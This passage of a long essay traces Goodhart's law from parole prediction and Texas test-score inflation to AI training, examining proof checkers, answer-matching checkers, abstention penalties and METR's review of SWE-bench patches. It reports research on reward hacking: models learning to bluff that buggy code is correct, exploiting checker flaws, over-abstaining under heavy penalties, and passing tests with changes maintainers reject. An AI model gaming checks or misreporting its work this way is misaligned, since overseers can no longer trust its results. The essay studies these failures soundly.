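Recht argues that the result follows almost by definition from how these studies score predictions. Suppose that 100 prisoners have identical records and that 80 of them would complete parole. A rule that predicts success for all 100 is right 80 times. An official who picks 20 of them at random as likely violators will on average be right only 68 times. He can beat the rule only if more than half of the men he picks would violate parole, and the first Illinois psychiatrist fell well short of that.

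The same reasoning applies to predictions given as probabilities. The Brier score, a common measure of error, averages the squared gap between prediction and outcome. If a share *q* of people with a given record succeed, and the predicted probability of success is *p*, the score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. When *q* is 0.8, for example, predicting 0.8 gives a score of 0.16, while predicting 1 gives 0.2. The best prediction for anyone in the group is therefore the group's past rate, if the future resembles the past. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", because choosing the measure largely determines which method will win.

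Clinicians object that they notice things a table leaves out. Meehl's example is a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will rightly ignore the table. Meehl accepted that clinicians can have such insights, but thought someone should still record how often those insights prove right. If a clinician's confident exceptions do worse than the table, the sensible policy is to follow the table.

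This reply is strong, but it applies to a limited set of problems. Meehl's comparison requires a short list of possible outcomes and machine-readable data, and it judges both methods by their average success. He thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions. Averaging also assumes that someone has decided how bad each kind of mistake is. The example above treats detaining a harmless man and releasing a dangerous one as equally bad. If the two mistakes were weighted differently, the official's 20 picks might be worth making. Even a good formula can go out of date as the population changes. Recht notes that medical risk scores may stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years.

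Burgess wanted a more liberal parole system, and he thought his method could be fairer and less political as well as more accurate. Under a published tally, a friend of the warden and a stranger with the same record get the same count, and either of them can check it. Porter values this kind of equality in a rule nobody can bend. The benefit depends on publishing the tally, though, and Recht quotes a critic who calls modern scores of this kind "an opaque decision-making system". Equal treatment also doesn't make the factors themselves fair. A man whom employers had unfairly turned away would lose the point Burgess gave for having held a job, even if the counting was impartial.

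### When people work towards the score

The evidence against fixed rules comes mostly from places where people know the rule and can gain from a high score. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities rely on it for control. Around the same time the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued more broadly that the more a social statistic counts in decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. These observations are now known as Goodhart's law and Campbell's law.

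Both rest on much the same mechanism. A proxy is useful because what people do to achieve the goal ordinarily raises the proxy too. A pupil who reads a great deal, for example, tends to do well on a reading test. Once the score brings rewards or penalties, people look for the easiest ways to raise it, and some of these contribute little to the goal. As effort shifts from the goal to the proxy, the score becomes a worse guide to the goal, even though nobody has changed how it is calculated.

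The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found many examples of distortion in American law schools, which *U.S. News & World Report* ranks every year, partly by the entrance-test scores of new students. Schools shifted scholarship money towards applicants with high scores, and some moved weaker applicants into part-time programmes, whose scores the magazine did not count at the time. Some also gave their own graduates short-term jobs to improve their employment figures. For their book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), Espeland and Sauder conducted more than 200 interviews with deans, other administrators and students. These interviews are good evidence of what schools did and why, but less useful for measuring how much legal education suffered.

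School testing offers better measurements, because American pupils often take two tests of the same subject with very different stakes. In Texas in the 1990s, pupils had to pass the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills to graduate from high school, and the state used the results in judging teachers and principals. A sample of pupils also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that had no consequences for them or their teachers. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the gains on the two tests.

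Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by between 0.31 and 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the racial or ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.49 would move an average pupil past about 69% of the earlier year's pupils, and a gain of 0.15 past about 56%. Black and Hispanic pupils gained more than white pupils on the state test, and the state's education commissioner had pointed to the narrowing gap as an achievement, but on NAEP the gains were nearly the same for white pupils and pupils of colour.

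Some of the progress was real. Texas's NAEP scores in fourth-grade mathematics rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations from 1992 to 1996, well above the national increase, although gains on the state test were larger. In Kentucky, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose sharply from 1992 to 1994 while NAEP scores fell slightly, according to the testing researcher Daniel Koretz, who called the state-test gains "bogus" in Education Week (2008).

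Klein and colleagues describe conditions in Texas that would make score inflation easy, though they did not investigate what caused the gap. The state published each year's questions, and the next year's were very similar in content and format. Teachers gave the test to their own pupils and said they spent especially large amounts of class time preparing for it. NAEP gives each pupil only a sample of a much larger set of questions, which makes it harder to prepare for. Some of the gap may have other causes, since the tests don't cover exactly the same skills, and making weak pupils repeat a year can raise a grade's average.

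The finding was controversial from the start. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* recounts that it appeared two weeks before a presidential election and seemed to contradict an earlier, highly favorable study of the state's NAEP gains from the same research institute, RAND. Both findings can be true. Texas pupils could do well on NAEP compared with similar pupils elsewhere, as the other study found, even if the state test exaggerated how fast they were improving.

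*Source of Lake Wobegon* disputes the evidence that high stakes cause score inflation, calling it "less than abundant". It says researchers rely on a study of one unnamed district with unnamed tests and dismiss deliberate cheating by educators as an explanation. Whether cheating explains the inflation matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to change the test or tighten security, but less for Campbell's law, because cheating also raises scores without improving students' reading.

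Later data suggest that the problem is widespread but usually smaller than it was in Texas. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) compare state tests with NAEP between 2009 and 2024 and find that state scores rose faster by an average of about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. At that rate the excess over four years would be 0.10, compared with 0.18 for white fourth-graders' reading in Texas. They also find that state results, once adjusted for the usual inflation and for random error, can sometimes estimate the true NAEP trend better than NAEP's own figures. This is because NAEP typically tests only about 1,750 pupils per subject and grade in each state, so its two-year changes contain a lot of random error, while state tests cover nearly everyone. A measure that people are under pressure to raise can therefore stay useful if someone keeps a separate measurement to correct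 it.

Wine has no such second measurement. Nguyen points out that someone who grows up drinking wines made to score well when tasted without food might never learn how much food can change a wine's taste. Scoring has removed some of the experiences that would show drinkers what the scores leave out.

Numbers can also distort decisions when nobody is trying to raise them. In *Does Counting Change What Counts?*, Chang et al. (2024) ran 21 experiments in which more than 23,000 people made choices such as whom to hire or where to donate. The options involved trade-offs between qualities given as numbers and qualities described in words. People tended to favour the option that was better on whichever quality was given as a number. A school board comparing a test score with a teacher's written account of a class may therefore give the score too much weight, even if every pupil earned it honestly.

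### What separates the two records

Burgess's study differed from the Texas testing programme in two important ways. First, his outcome, whether a man violated parole, was measured separately from his formula. Texas officials treated rising scores as the achievement itself, and it took another test to show that the two differed. Second, Burgess's subjects had no chance to adapt, because he applied his formula to men whose parole records already existed. If Illinois had announced that a work history was worth a point, some prisoners would surely have found an employer willing to write a letter.

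The success of formulas in studies like Meehl's is therefore weak evidence for using a formula as a target. It shows that a rule can combine information well when people agree on the outcome and those being scored can't change their scores without changing their likely outcomes. Rankings and school tests lack one or both of these conditions. Deans can disagree about what makes a good law school, and all of them can adapt to the ranking.

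The effect of antibiotics meets Nguyen's three conditions for trustworthy measurement: stability across contexts, mechanical counting and no value decision. Antibiotics work on most people regardless of place or culture, and people can measure their effect by checking whether the bacteria are gone. Health is much harder to measure. Drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, Nguyen compares a sprinter who would accept pain in later life for a chance at an Olympic medal with a walker who wants to avoid pain for as long as possible. They can agree that a torn ligament is bad and still need different things from a healthy knee, so no single score can serve both. These three conditions concern the quality being measured. The Texas case suggests a fourth, that the people being measured can't raise the number without improving that quality.

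Few measures meet all of these conditions, and refusing to measure has drawbacks too. Recht, who is wary of handing decisions to formulas when writing about Meehl, writes in *The Quantification Trap* (2026) that making society computable has "dramatic benefits paired with every cost". Shared figures let people ask clear questions and act together on a large scale, but they also crowd out nuance and expert discretion. A parole board that rejected Burgess's count because it left out too much would have had to go back to the psychiatrists, one of whom was wrong about 70% of the men he expected to fail.

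In AI training, one of these conditions clearly fails. Reinforcement learning changes a model to make it score higher, so the model always adapts to the checker. This is harmless when the score and the goal are the same, as when the task is to multiply 37 by 29. For any other check, a laboratory needs to ask whether the quality it wants is the same wherever people will use the model, and whether a program can detect that quality or only something that usually accompanies it. If passing depends on a value decision, the laboratory also needs to ask who made that decision and whether the model's users would have made the same one. Finally, it needs to ask whether a model could learn to pass without gaining the ability the check is supposed to measure, and whether anyone has a separate test that would reveal this, as Texas had in NAEP.

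## What choices are built into a single checker?

The strongest candidate for a neutral checker is a formal proof checker such as Lean, a programming language in which people or models write theorems and proofs in full logical detail. A small core program, the kernel, tests whether each step follows from the axioms (the starting assumptions) and earlier steps. Once people have settled the axioms and the statement of the theorem, the result doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Two mathematicians can disagree about whether a proof is elegant, or whether the theorem was worth proving, and still get the same result from the kernel. DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training because it was difficult to tell whether they were correct, and formal checking removes that obstacle.

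The guarantee covers only the formal statement, though, and someone has to translate the original problem into Lean. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examined five widely used collections of Lean problems and their later versions, about 10,000 problems, and found that most defects arise in translation. For example, Lean's natural numbers don't include negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A translator who forgets this can change what a theorem means without any warning from the software. One translation kept an inequality but dropped the instruction to work out when its two sides are equal, so a proof of half the problem would count as a full solution. Another contained contradictory assumptions. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a model could prove that theorem without solving the problem.

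Sometimes the original problem was wrong. One gave a general solution to the equation *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy* with two of its variables swapped. No valid proof of such a statement exists, so even a perfect model would fail. Defects can therefore lower a model's score as well as raise it. Automated tools flagged 4,833 possible defects across the collections, and a machine could confirm 398 of them, for instance with a counterexample. The total includes false alarms and repeats across versions, so it is not an error rate.

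The software around the kernel involves choices too. In older versions of Lean, a bug let one search command report success without a kernel-checked proof, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues attribute at least three published solutions from the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to this bug. Another command runs faster by relying on Lean's compiler as well as the kernel, and compiler bugs have produced "proofs" of false statements. A laboratory has to decide which commands and extra axioms to allow. These are mostly questions of technical care, and few people would dispute the answers. People still have to judge whether the formal statement captures what someone meant, but any mathematician can read it. Of the checkers in common use, this one comes closest to a neutral standard.

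### When are two answers the same?

Most mathematical rewards come from comparing final answers, which leaves more choices to the developer. A checker needs rules for where to look for the answer, how to clean it up and when to treat two expressions as equal. *DeepSeek-R1* describes requiring the model to put its final answer in a specified place, such as a box. A checker that looks only in the box will fail a correct answer written anywhere else. The paper also describes a separate reward, weighted equally with correctness, for enclosing the reasoning in the right tags.

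It isn't always obvious whether two answers should count as equal. The fractions 12/36 and 1/3 are equal, but many teachers would mark down 12/36. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as a pair that rule-based checkers can fail to match. They should match if the question asks how long a journey takes, but not if it asks for three hours in minutes, because "3 hours" only repeats the question.

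In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured how much these rules differ in practice. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them artificial, in ways that could not change their meaning. Four checkers then compared each rewritten answer with the original, so any rejection was a mistake. On only the kinds of rewriting that each checker is supposed to handle, the most lenient checker passed 95.2% and the strictest passed 53.8%. Two settings of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. Under the library's default setting, 93% of the mistakes came from spaces and punctuation, and a full stop after an answer could turn a pass into a fail.

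One checker also made the opposite mistake, accepting wrong answers. It treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than one part in 10,000, so it rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct number was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer from 10,000 up. For example, it would reject 1,074 as the answer to 37 × 29, which is 1,073, but accept 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000. This tolerance is sensible for a measurement in physics but plainly wrong for a counting problem. The same checker returned no verdict on 12.7% of the valid rewritings, because it crashed or ran out of time. A laboratory has to decide whether to score such an attempt 0 or drop it from training.

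Xin did not measure how often models write answers in these forms, so we can't tell from the figures how many rewards a laboratory would lose. A model in training can also learn to leave out the full stop. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checker errors, including one in which a checker wrongly rejected answers in English and the model learned to reply in Chinese.

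### Tests, limits and credit for reasoning

When a checker tests code, someone has to choose which inputs to try and how long a program may run. DeepSeek collected more than 7,600 problems from two programming-contest sites. The sites keep their own tests private, so DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs to generate test inputs, and used known correct solutions to discard invalid tests. It then kept the tests that exposed flaws in known wrong solutions. The method is careful, but it is best at catching the kinds of mistakes people had already made, and a new kind may get through.

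Some of the generated inputs were deliberately large so that inefficient programs would exceed the time limit. *DeepSeek-R1* describes hidden tests that assess performance as well as correctness. This is normal for programming contests, where speed is part of the task. A scientist who plans to run a script once might prefer a slower program that is easier to read, but a contest checker doesn't reward readability.

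Limits on output length also affect the reward. DeepSeek allowed R1-Zero up to 32,768 tokens per attempt for the first 8,200 training steps and 65,536 after that. Accuracy and response length both jumped when the limit rose. An attempt that reaches the limit before giving an answer leaves an answer checker nothing to match, even if the reasoning was going well. Gupta and Joshi report that penalizing such attempts adds noise to the reward, while ignoring them helps when the limit is short but not when it is long.

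The developer also decides whether to grade the working as well as the final answer. A pupil who cancels the sixes in 16/64 gets the correct answer, 1/4, but the same method wrongly turns 13/34 into 1/4. A checker that tests only the final answer passes the first attempt, so training reinforces the faulty method. Gupta and Joshi call the usual decision to reward a correct final answer "already a choice", because anyone who wanted valid reasoning would count that pass as an error. Developers still have good reasons to check only the answer. Checking each step usually requires a learned grader, which DeepSeek avoided because models can exploit one, and it can penalize an unfamiliar method that works.

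DeepSeek did reward one feature of R1's reasoning, the share of its words in the target language. This reward slightly reduced the model's performance, but the company accepted the loss because the reward "aligns with human preferences, making it more readable".

The language reward can have a large effect on a particular update. DeepSeek added the language score directly to the other rewards. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are correct, four of them entirely in the target language and four with 90% of their words in it. Without the language reward, the attempts would tie and the model would learn nothing from them. With it, their totals differ by 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so GRPO gives the first four +1 and the others −1, the same values it gives when half the attempts are right and half are wrong. On problems the model already solves reliably, the preference for one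 language can determine the whole direction of the update.

### Which mistake is worse?

A checker can fail a correct answer (a false rejection) or pass a wrong one (a false acceptance). Looser rules for matching answers usually reduce false rejections and increase false acceptances, so a developer who can't eliminate both has to decide how much each one matters.

Philosophers of science have argued about a similar decision since the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that scientists make value judgments as part of doing science. He reasons that scientists accept or reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, accepting the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient takes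 very strong evidence, because an error could kill people. Philosophers call this risk of error inductive risk. Heather Douglas developed the argument from 2000 onwards, and *Inductive Risk* quotes her view that scientists should weigh the consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly".

Richard Jeffrey rejected the premise in *Valuation and acceptance of scientific hypotheses* (1956), arguing that a scientist's job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses, not to accept or reject them. A scientist could report a 97% probability that the drug is safe, and a hospital and a veterinary clinic could then apply their own values to that figure and make different decisions. Another philosopher, Levi, objected that the argument from inductive risk confuses deciding what to believe with deciding what to do. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, contends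 that Douglas and others have not refuted either objection.

Whether or not these objections hold for science, neither applies to a pass/fail reward. The checker can't report a 97% probability that an answer is correct and leave the decision to someone else, because it has to return 1 or 0. The reward is also part of an action, since the training software uses it to change the model. A developer could use the probability as the reward, but that choice would still determine how strongly training pushes the model towards a doubtful answer.

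The choice between a strict checker and a lenient one can depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a model makes 1,000 attempts and 300 are right. A strict checker rejects 24% of the right answers and accepts 2% of the wrong ones, for 72 false rejections and 14 false acceptances. A lenient checker rejects 5% of the right answers and accepts 10% of the wrong ones, for 15 false rejections and 70 false acceptances. The strict checker makes 86 mistakes in total, and the lenient one makes 85.

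If a false acceptance is *c* times as bad as a false rejection, the strict checker's weighted error total is 72 + 14*c* and the lenient one's is 15 + 70*c*. The strict checker is better only if *c* is greater than 57 ÷ 56, or about 1.02. Measuring the checkers' accuracy therefore can't settle which one to use. A developer who thinks accepting a wrong answer is twice as bad as rejecting a right one should choose the strict checker, and one who thinks it is half as bad should choose the lenient one.

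The break-even point also moves as the model improves, even if both checkers keep the same error rates:

| Right answers out of 1,000 | Strict checker: false rejections, false acceptances | Lenient checker: false rejections, false acceptances | Strict is better if *c* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24, 18 | 5, 90 | 0.26 |
| 300 | 72, 14 | 15, 70 | 1.02 |
| 700 | 168, 6 | 35, 30 | 5.54 |

The lenient checker can accept many bad answers when most attempts are wrong, while the strict checker rejects many good ones when most are right. A developer who chose the strict checker at the start because *c* was 2 would have reason to switch later, as more attempts became right, even if the developer's values stayed the same.

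Real checkers can differ even more. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Rule-based checkers do worse outside mathematics, accepting only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions.

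### What is a guess worth?

A checker also needs a rule for "I don't know". The usual pass/fail reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so admitting ignorance scores the same as being wrong. Suppose a model attempts a hard question eight times, with one lucky guess, six wrong guesses and one "I don't know". Under GRPO, the lucky guess gets an advantage of +2.65, while the "I don't know" and the wrong guesses each get −0.38.

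A penalty for wrong answers can make guessing score worse on average than saying "I don't know". Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −λ. If the model has probability *p* of being right, answering scores *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than λ ÷ (1 + λ). With λ = 0, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. The threshold rises to 50% with λ = 1, 75% with λ = 3 and 90% with λ = 9.

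In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this argument to explain why models confidently state falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They argue that models face tests that penalize uncertainty, as some school exams do. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined scored answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. Their argument is about tests as well as training, but the same arithmetic applies to a reward.

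Their remedy is to state the threshold and the matching penalty in each question. (For a 75% threshold they print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.) They say the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm from an error, but that this is impractical because the harm varies too much with the problem, the application and the users. Any one penalty is therefore somewhat arbitrary, and hiding it would build one level of caution into the model for everybody. Stating it tells the model how cautious to be, and a model that can adjust to every threshold could suit a doctor at a 90% threshold and a quiz player at 0%.

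Adjusting the reward changes behaviour. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for declining to answer can significantly reduce wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

Models trained for reasoning also appear to abstain less. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu et al., 2025) compared models on factual questions. DeepSeek-V3 left 480 questions unanswered, while R1, which DeepSeek built from the same base model, left 81. On questions that both attempted, R1 was more accurate (34.6% against 27.5%), and its confidence matched its accuracy better. But its accuracy on the additional questions it attempted was only modest, so it often gave a wrong answer where V3 had abstained.

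Verifiable rewards may not be the main reason models leave fewer questions unanswered. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model left 2,492 questions unanswered before reinforcement learning and 63 after, with no gain in accuracy on shared questions. But a version trained only to imitate R1's written answers left almost as few unanswered, at 76. Tu and colleagues say that the drawback is neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR. The imitating model may have learned this behavior from R1, so the comparison can't rule out rewards as the original source.

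The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of abstaining, on questions it can't answer correctly. This rate can't be used to tell which reward, if any, made a model prone to guessing, because models also differ in their data, other training and the effort setting used in the test.

### Rewards that teach bluffing

An experiment in *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, November 2026) tested the effect of the reward directly. It asked small models whether a Python function was correct. A model could answer that the function was buggy and give an input on which it failed, which a program could check. It could also answer that the function was correct, which tests can never fully confirm. The experiment gave a fixed reward *b* for answering "correct", without checking the answer, and a reward *r* for a bug report that passed the check.

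A model that calls a buggy function "correct" is bluffing, and it always receives a reward of *b*. An honest attempt receives *r* only if the model finds a failing input, which happens with probability *p*, so its average reward is *pr*. One model found a failing input in 73.5% of its attempts. If *b* and *r* were both 1, that model would average 0.735 for honest attempts and 1 for bluffing. The simplest prediction is that a model will keep making honest attempts when *pr* is greater than *b*, and no run above that threshold ended with the model bluffing almost all the time. When *pr* was 0.95 times *b*, both code models ended up leaving nearly all bugs unreported.

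Raising the reward for honest reports improved the results only up to a point. When *pr* was three times *b*, the two models classified only 45% and 52% of correct functions as correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. They had learned to report bugs that did not exist. Choosing a good ratio of *pr* to *b* therefore raises Rudner's problem again, because it depends on how bad a missed bug is compared with a false alarm.

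The checker still helped honesty recover. In a logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov compared it with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start. Just below the threshold, all four runs with the checker recovered to between 68% and 85% honesty, while all four lottery runs collapsed. The checker rewarded only valid attempts, so the model got better at making them and honesty earned more reward. In ten models that had collapsed into bluffing on this task, a simple classifier could still separate true cases from false ones using the model's internal activations, so training had not erased the information needed to answer correctly.

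The same study tried the 1, 0 and −λ reward on school mathematics, with a model that initially got 70.1% of its answers right. The predicted threshold was λ = 0.701 ÷ 0.299, or about 2.3. With a penalty of about 2.9, slightly above the threshold, the model kept answering. With a penalty of about 9, it ended up saying it didn't know on at least 97% of problems. A model that knew its own abilities well would presumably have kept answering the problems it nearly always solved. The formula gives the best policy for a given level of confidence, but training may not produce a model that can tell its easy questions from its hard ones. The study's models had fewer than four billion parameters, and larger ones might learn the distinction better.

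### When do checker errors matter?

A checker's error rate poorly predicts the damage it will do in training. Gupta and Joshi conclude that this damage depends more on whether the model can learn to produce the outputs that the checker wrongly accepts.

Random errors mostly slow learning down. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and a Qwen model still improved from about 5% to 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. In a simple model, random errors multiply the strength of the training signal by one minus the sum of the two error rates. The invented strict checker keeps 1 − 0.24 − 0.02, or 74%, of the signal, and the lenient one keeps 1 − 0.05 − 0.10, or 85%. This favours the lenient checker if its errors are random. But a Llama model collapsed with 30% of the rewards reversed. False acceptances also do more harm than false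 rejections when the multiplier is the same.

Errors that a model can trigger are much more harmful. Researchers built an arithmetic checker that wrongly accepted any answer with a certain feature. When that feature was the word "python", the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When it was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A version of the error that occurred only half the time did little harm, because right answers earned more reward. If the lenient checker's 10% of false acceptances included an error that a model could reliably trigger, its advantage in signal strength would be worthless.

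Ordinary test suites consistently accept many wrong programs in ways that a model can't easily exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on the same 250 tasks, using either about three tests per task or about 105. The smaller set inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, and nearly half of the wrongly rewarded attempts in the main experiment were confirmed bugs. Yet the models trained with it did only 0.20 points worse on new tasks. The models had already produced the wrong programs before training, and training did not make them more common. Zhang limits the result to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trained for 400 steps, and a larger model trained for longer might find more to exploit.

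Evidence on larger models and other subjects is thin. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. One Qwen model gained 21.4 points on the MATH-500 benchmark from completely random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones, while models from two other families gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen many of the test problems. An experiment with this kind of model and benchmark could make a bad checker look harmless.

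Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that reward can rise while correctness falls, and that a laboratory can't tell from its training records alone whether this is happening. The reward depends only on which answers the checker accepts, so the scores and updates are the same whether or not those answers are right. Detecting the errors takes separate information, much as Texas needed a second test to reveal its inflated scores. In the paper's experiments, independent checks on some of the accepted answers were enough to correct the training, so that wrong answers became rarer and right ones more common. Someone has to supply the standard of correctness for those checks, because the original checker lacked it.

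## How far does passing the test differ from doing the work well?

Researchers can compare automatic checks with professional judgment more directly in software than in most fields. Open-source projects consider changes proposed by outsiders, and the developers who run each project, called maintainers, decide whether to merge them into the project's code. Researchers can run an automatic test on a change, have a maintainer review the same change, and measure how often the two results agree.

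### How SWE-bench grades a change

The best-known comparisons use SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark built from past work on 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives a model an issue (a bug report or request filed with the project) and the code as it stood before anyone addressed the issue. The model edits the code without seeing the tests used to grade its changes.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should start passing once a change resolves the issue. Tests in the second set already pass on the old code and must keep passing, which guards against changes that break something else. A change has to pass every test in both sets, so one that passes 199 of 200 tests scores the same as one that does nothing.

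In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500 that seemed clear and fair. This set, SWE-bench Verified, became the standard measure of progress in AI coding.

SWE-bench is used to evaluate finished models, not to train them, but laboratories use the same design for rewards. *SWE-Master* (2026), which describes a method for training coding models, gives a reward of 1 if a change passes all the tests of both kinds and 0 otherwise. *GLM-5* (2026), a model report, describes more than 10,000 training environments built from real issues in nine programming languages, with the same two kinds of test. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends running a project's tests as the main reward for fixing issues whenever such tests exist. SWE-bench's mistakes are therefore good evidence of what can go wrong in these rewards, though not of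 how often it goes wrong in any one laboratory's training data.

### What maintainers thought of changes that passed

METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, asked four active maintainers to review 296 AI-written code changes, most of which had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The others work on Sphinx, which generates documentation, and pytest, a testing tool. The AI-written changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and METR didn't tell them who or what had written each change.

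The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. METR treated that as the best score anyone could expect from such a review and divided the models' scores from maintainers by it, so a model whose changes the maintainers would merge on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%. The maintainers' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the tests' scores with this adjustment and 34.9 points lower without it. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks but wrote a change that maintainers would merge on only about 23% (about 33% after the adjustment).

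The adjusted gap is too uncertain to report to a decimal place. With only 47 human changes, the true acceptance rate could easily be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and METR's margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty. Across that range, the adjusted gap would be between 16 and 30 points, which is still large.

Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes failed on what METR calls core functionality, meaning they had bugs or didn't resolve the issue. The tests missed these failures, presumably because they didn't include the inputs that would have exposed them. Other changes resolved the issue but broke another part of the project, so the tests for existing behaviour had gaps too. In principle, more and better tests could catch both kinds of mistake.

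Maintainers also rejected changes for code quality problems, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's standards. More tests of this kind wouldn't catch these problems, because the program already behaves as the tests require. The problems show up later, when someone has to read or modify the code. An earlier study, METR (2025), lists other such defects, including missing documentation, brittle code and too few new tests. The 2026 reviewers had instructions to ignore missing tests, which made the comparison more favorable to the models than a real review would be.

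Two models can get almost the same test results and still differ in quality. Of the reviewed changes, 61 from GPT-5 and 63 from Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed the tests, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker at code quality than the Claude models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's improvement over Claude 4 Opus was also mostly in code quality, which test scores don't reflect.

Other researchers have tried to count only the changes that pass but are wrong. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified in which 7.8% of passing changes were incorrect, and another study of 251 changes from an older system where the figure was 12.75%. *SWE-ABS* (2026) adds tests to SWE-bench Verified. Some run code that the original tests never ran, and others catch plausible but wrong changes that the researchers generated on purpose. According to *Patch correctness in automated program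 repair* (2026), a review of this research, the added tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 changes that had passed the original tests, or about 20%.

These estimates cover different models, so they can't be subtracted from METR's result. Still, METR's maintainers rejected roughly 60% of the AI-written changes that passed, compared with 32% of the human ones. Bugs alone probably don't explain so many rejections, so code quality and the maintainers' inconsistency probably account for a good deal of them.

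### How much weight can the maintainers' verdicts bear?

The maintainers rejected about a third of the changes that had been merged into their own projects. As with the Illinois psychiatrists, the verdict on a borderline case may depend on who gives it.

METR's data contain a partial answer to this objection. The maintainers also rated how close each change was to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way there. When METR recalculated the models' scores using this lower bar, the new scores were still only about half as high as the test scores. If the gap came only from fussiness over the last few details, it should have shrunk much more.

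METR also reports that the adjusted gap differed by project, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so it is unclear whether the project or the reviewer was unusually strict. METR acknowledges that reviewers might have recognized human changes because they were already in the project, or guessed from the style that a model had written others. If that made reviewers more generous to the human changes, the adjusted gap is too large.

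METR says it did not find a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again, and METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. These are good reasons not to read the study as a verdict on AI programmers, but they matter less for judging the tests, because the changes passed them as submitted.

The models are also old by late-2026 standards. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports study co-author Joel Becker's comment that capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap closes fast. METR had estimated that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a human about 50 minutes, going by the tests, or about 8 minutes, going by the maintainers' decisions. At Becker's pace, a model would make up that difference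 in roughly 8 to 16 months.

But newer models also do better on the tests. For the two measures to converge, the maintainers' scores would have to rise faster than the test scores, and METR found weak evidence that they rose 9.6 points a year more slowly. That difference is not significant at the usual 5% level, and it mostly disappears when the sample includes only the leading model at each date.

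### Tests that reject good work

*SWE-ABS* describes passing the original tests as necessary for a correct change, though not sufficient. OpenAI's audits suggest that it often isn't necessary either.

For the first audit, published in February 2026, OpenAI selected the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI concluded that 82 of them (59.4%) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for a very capable model or person. Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the full benchmark, not counting any flawed tasks among the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit.

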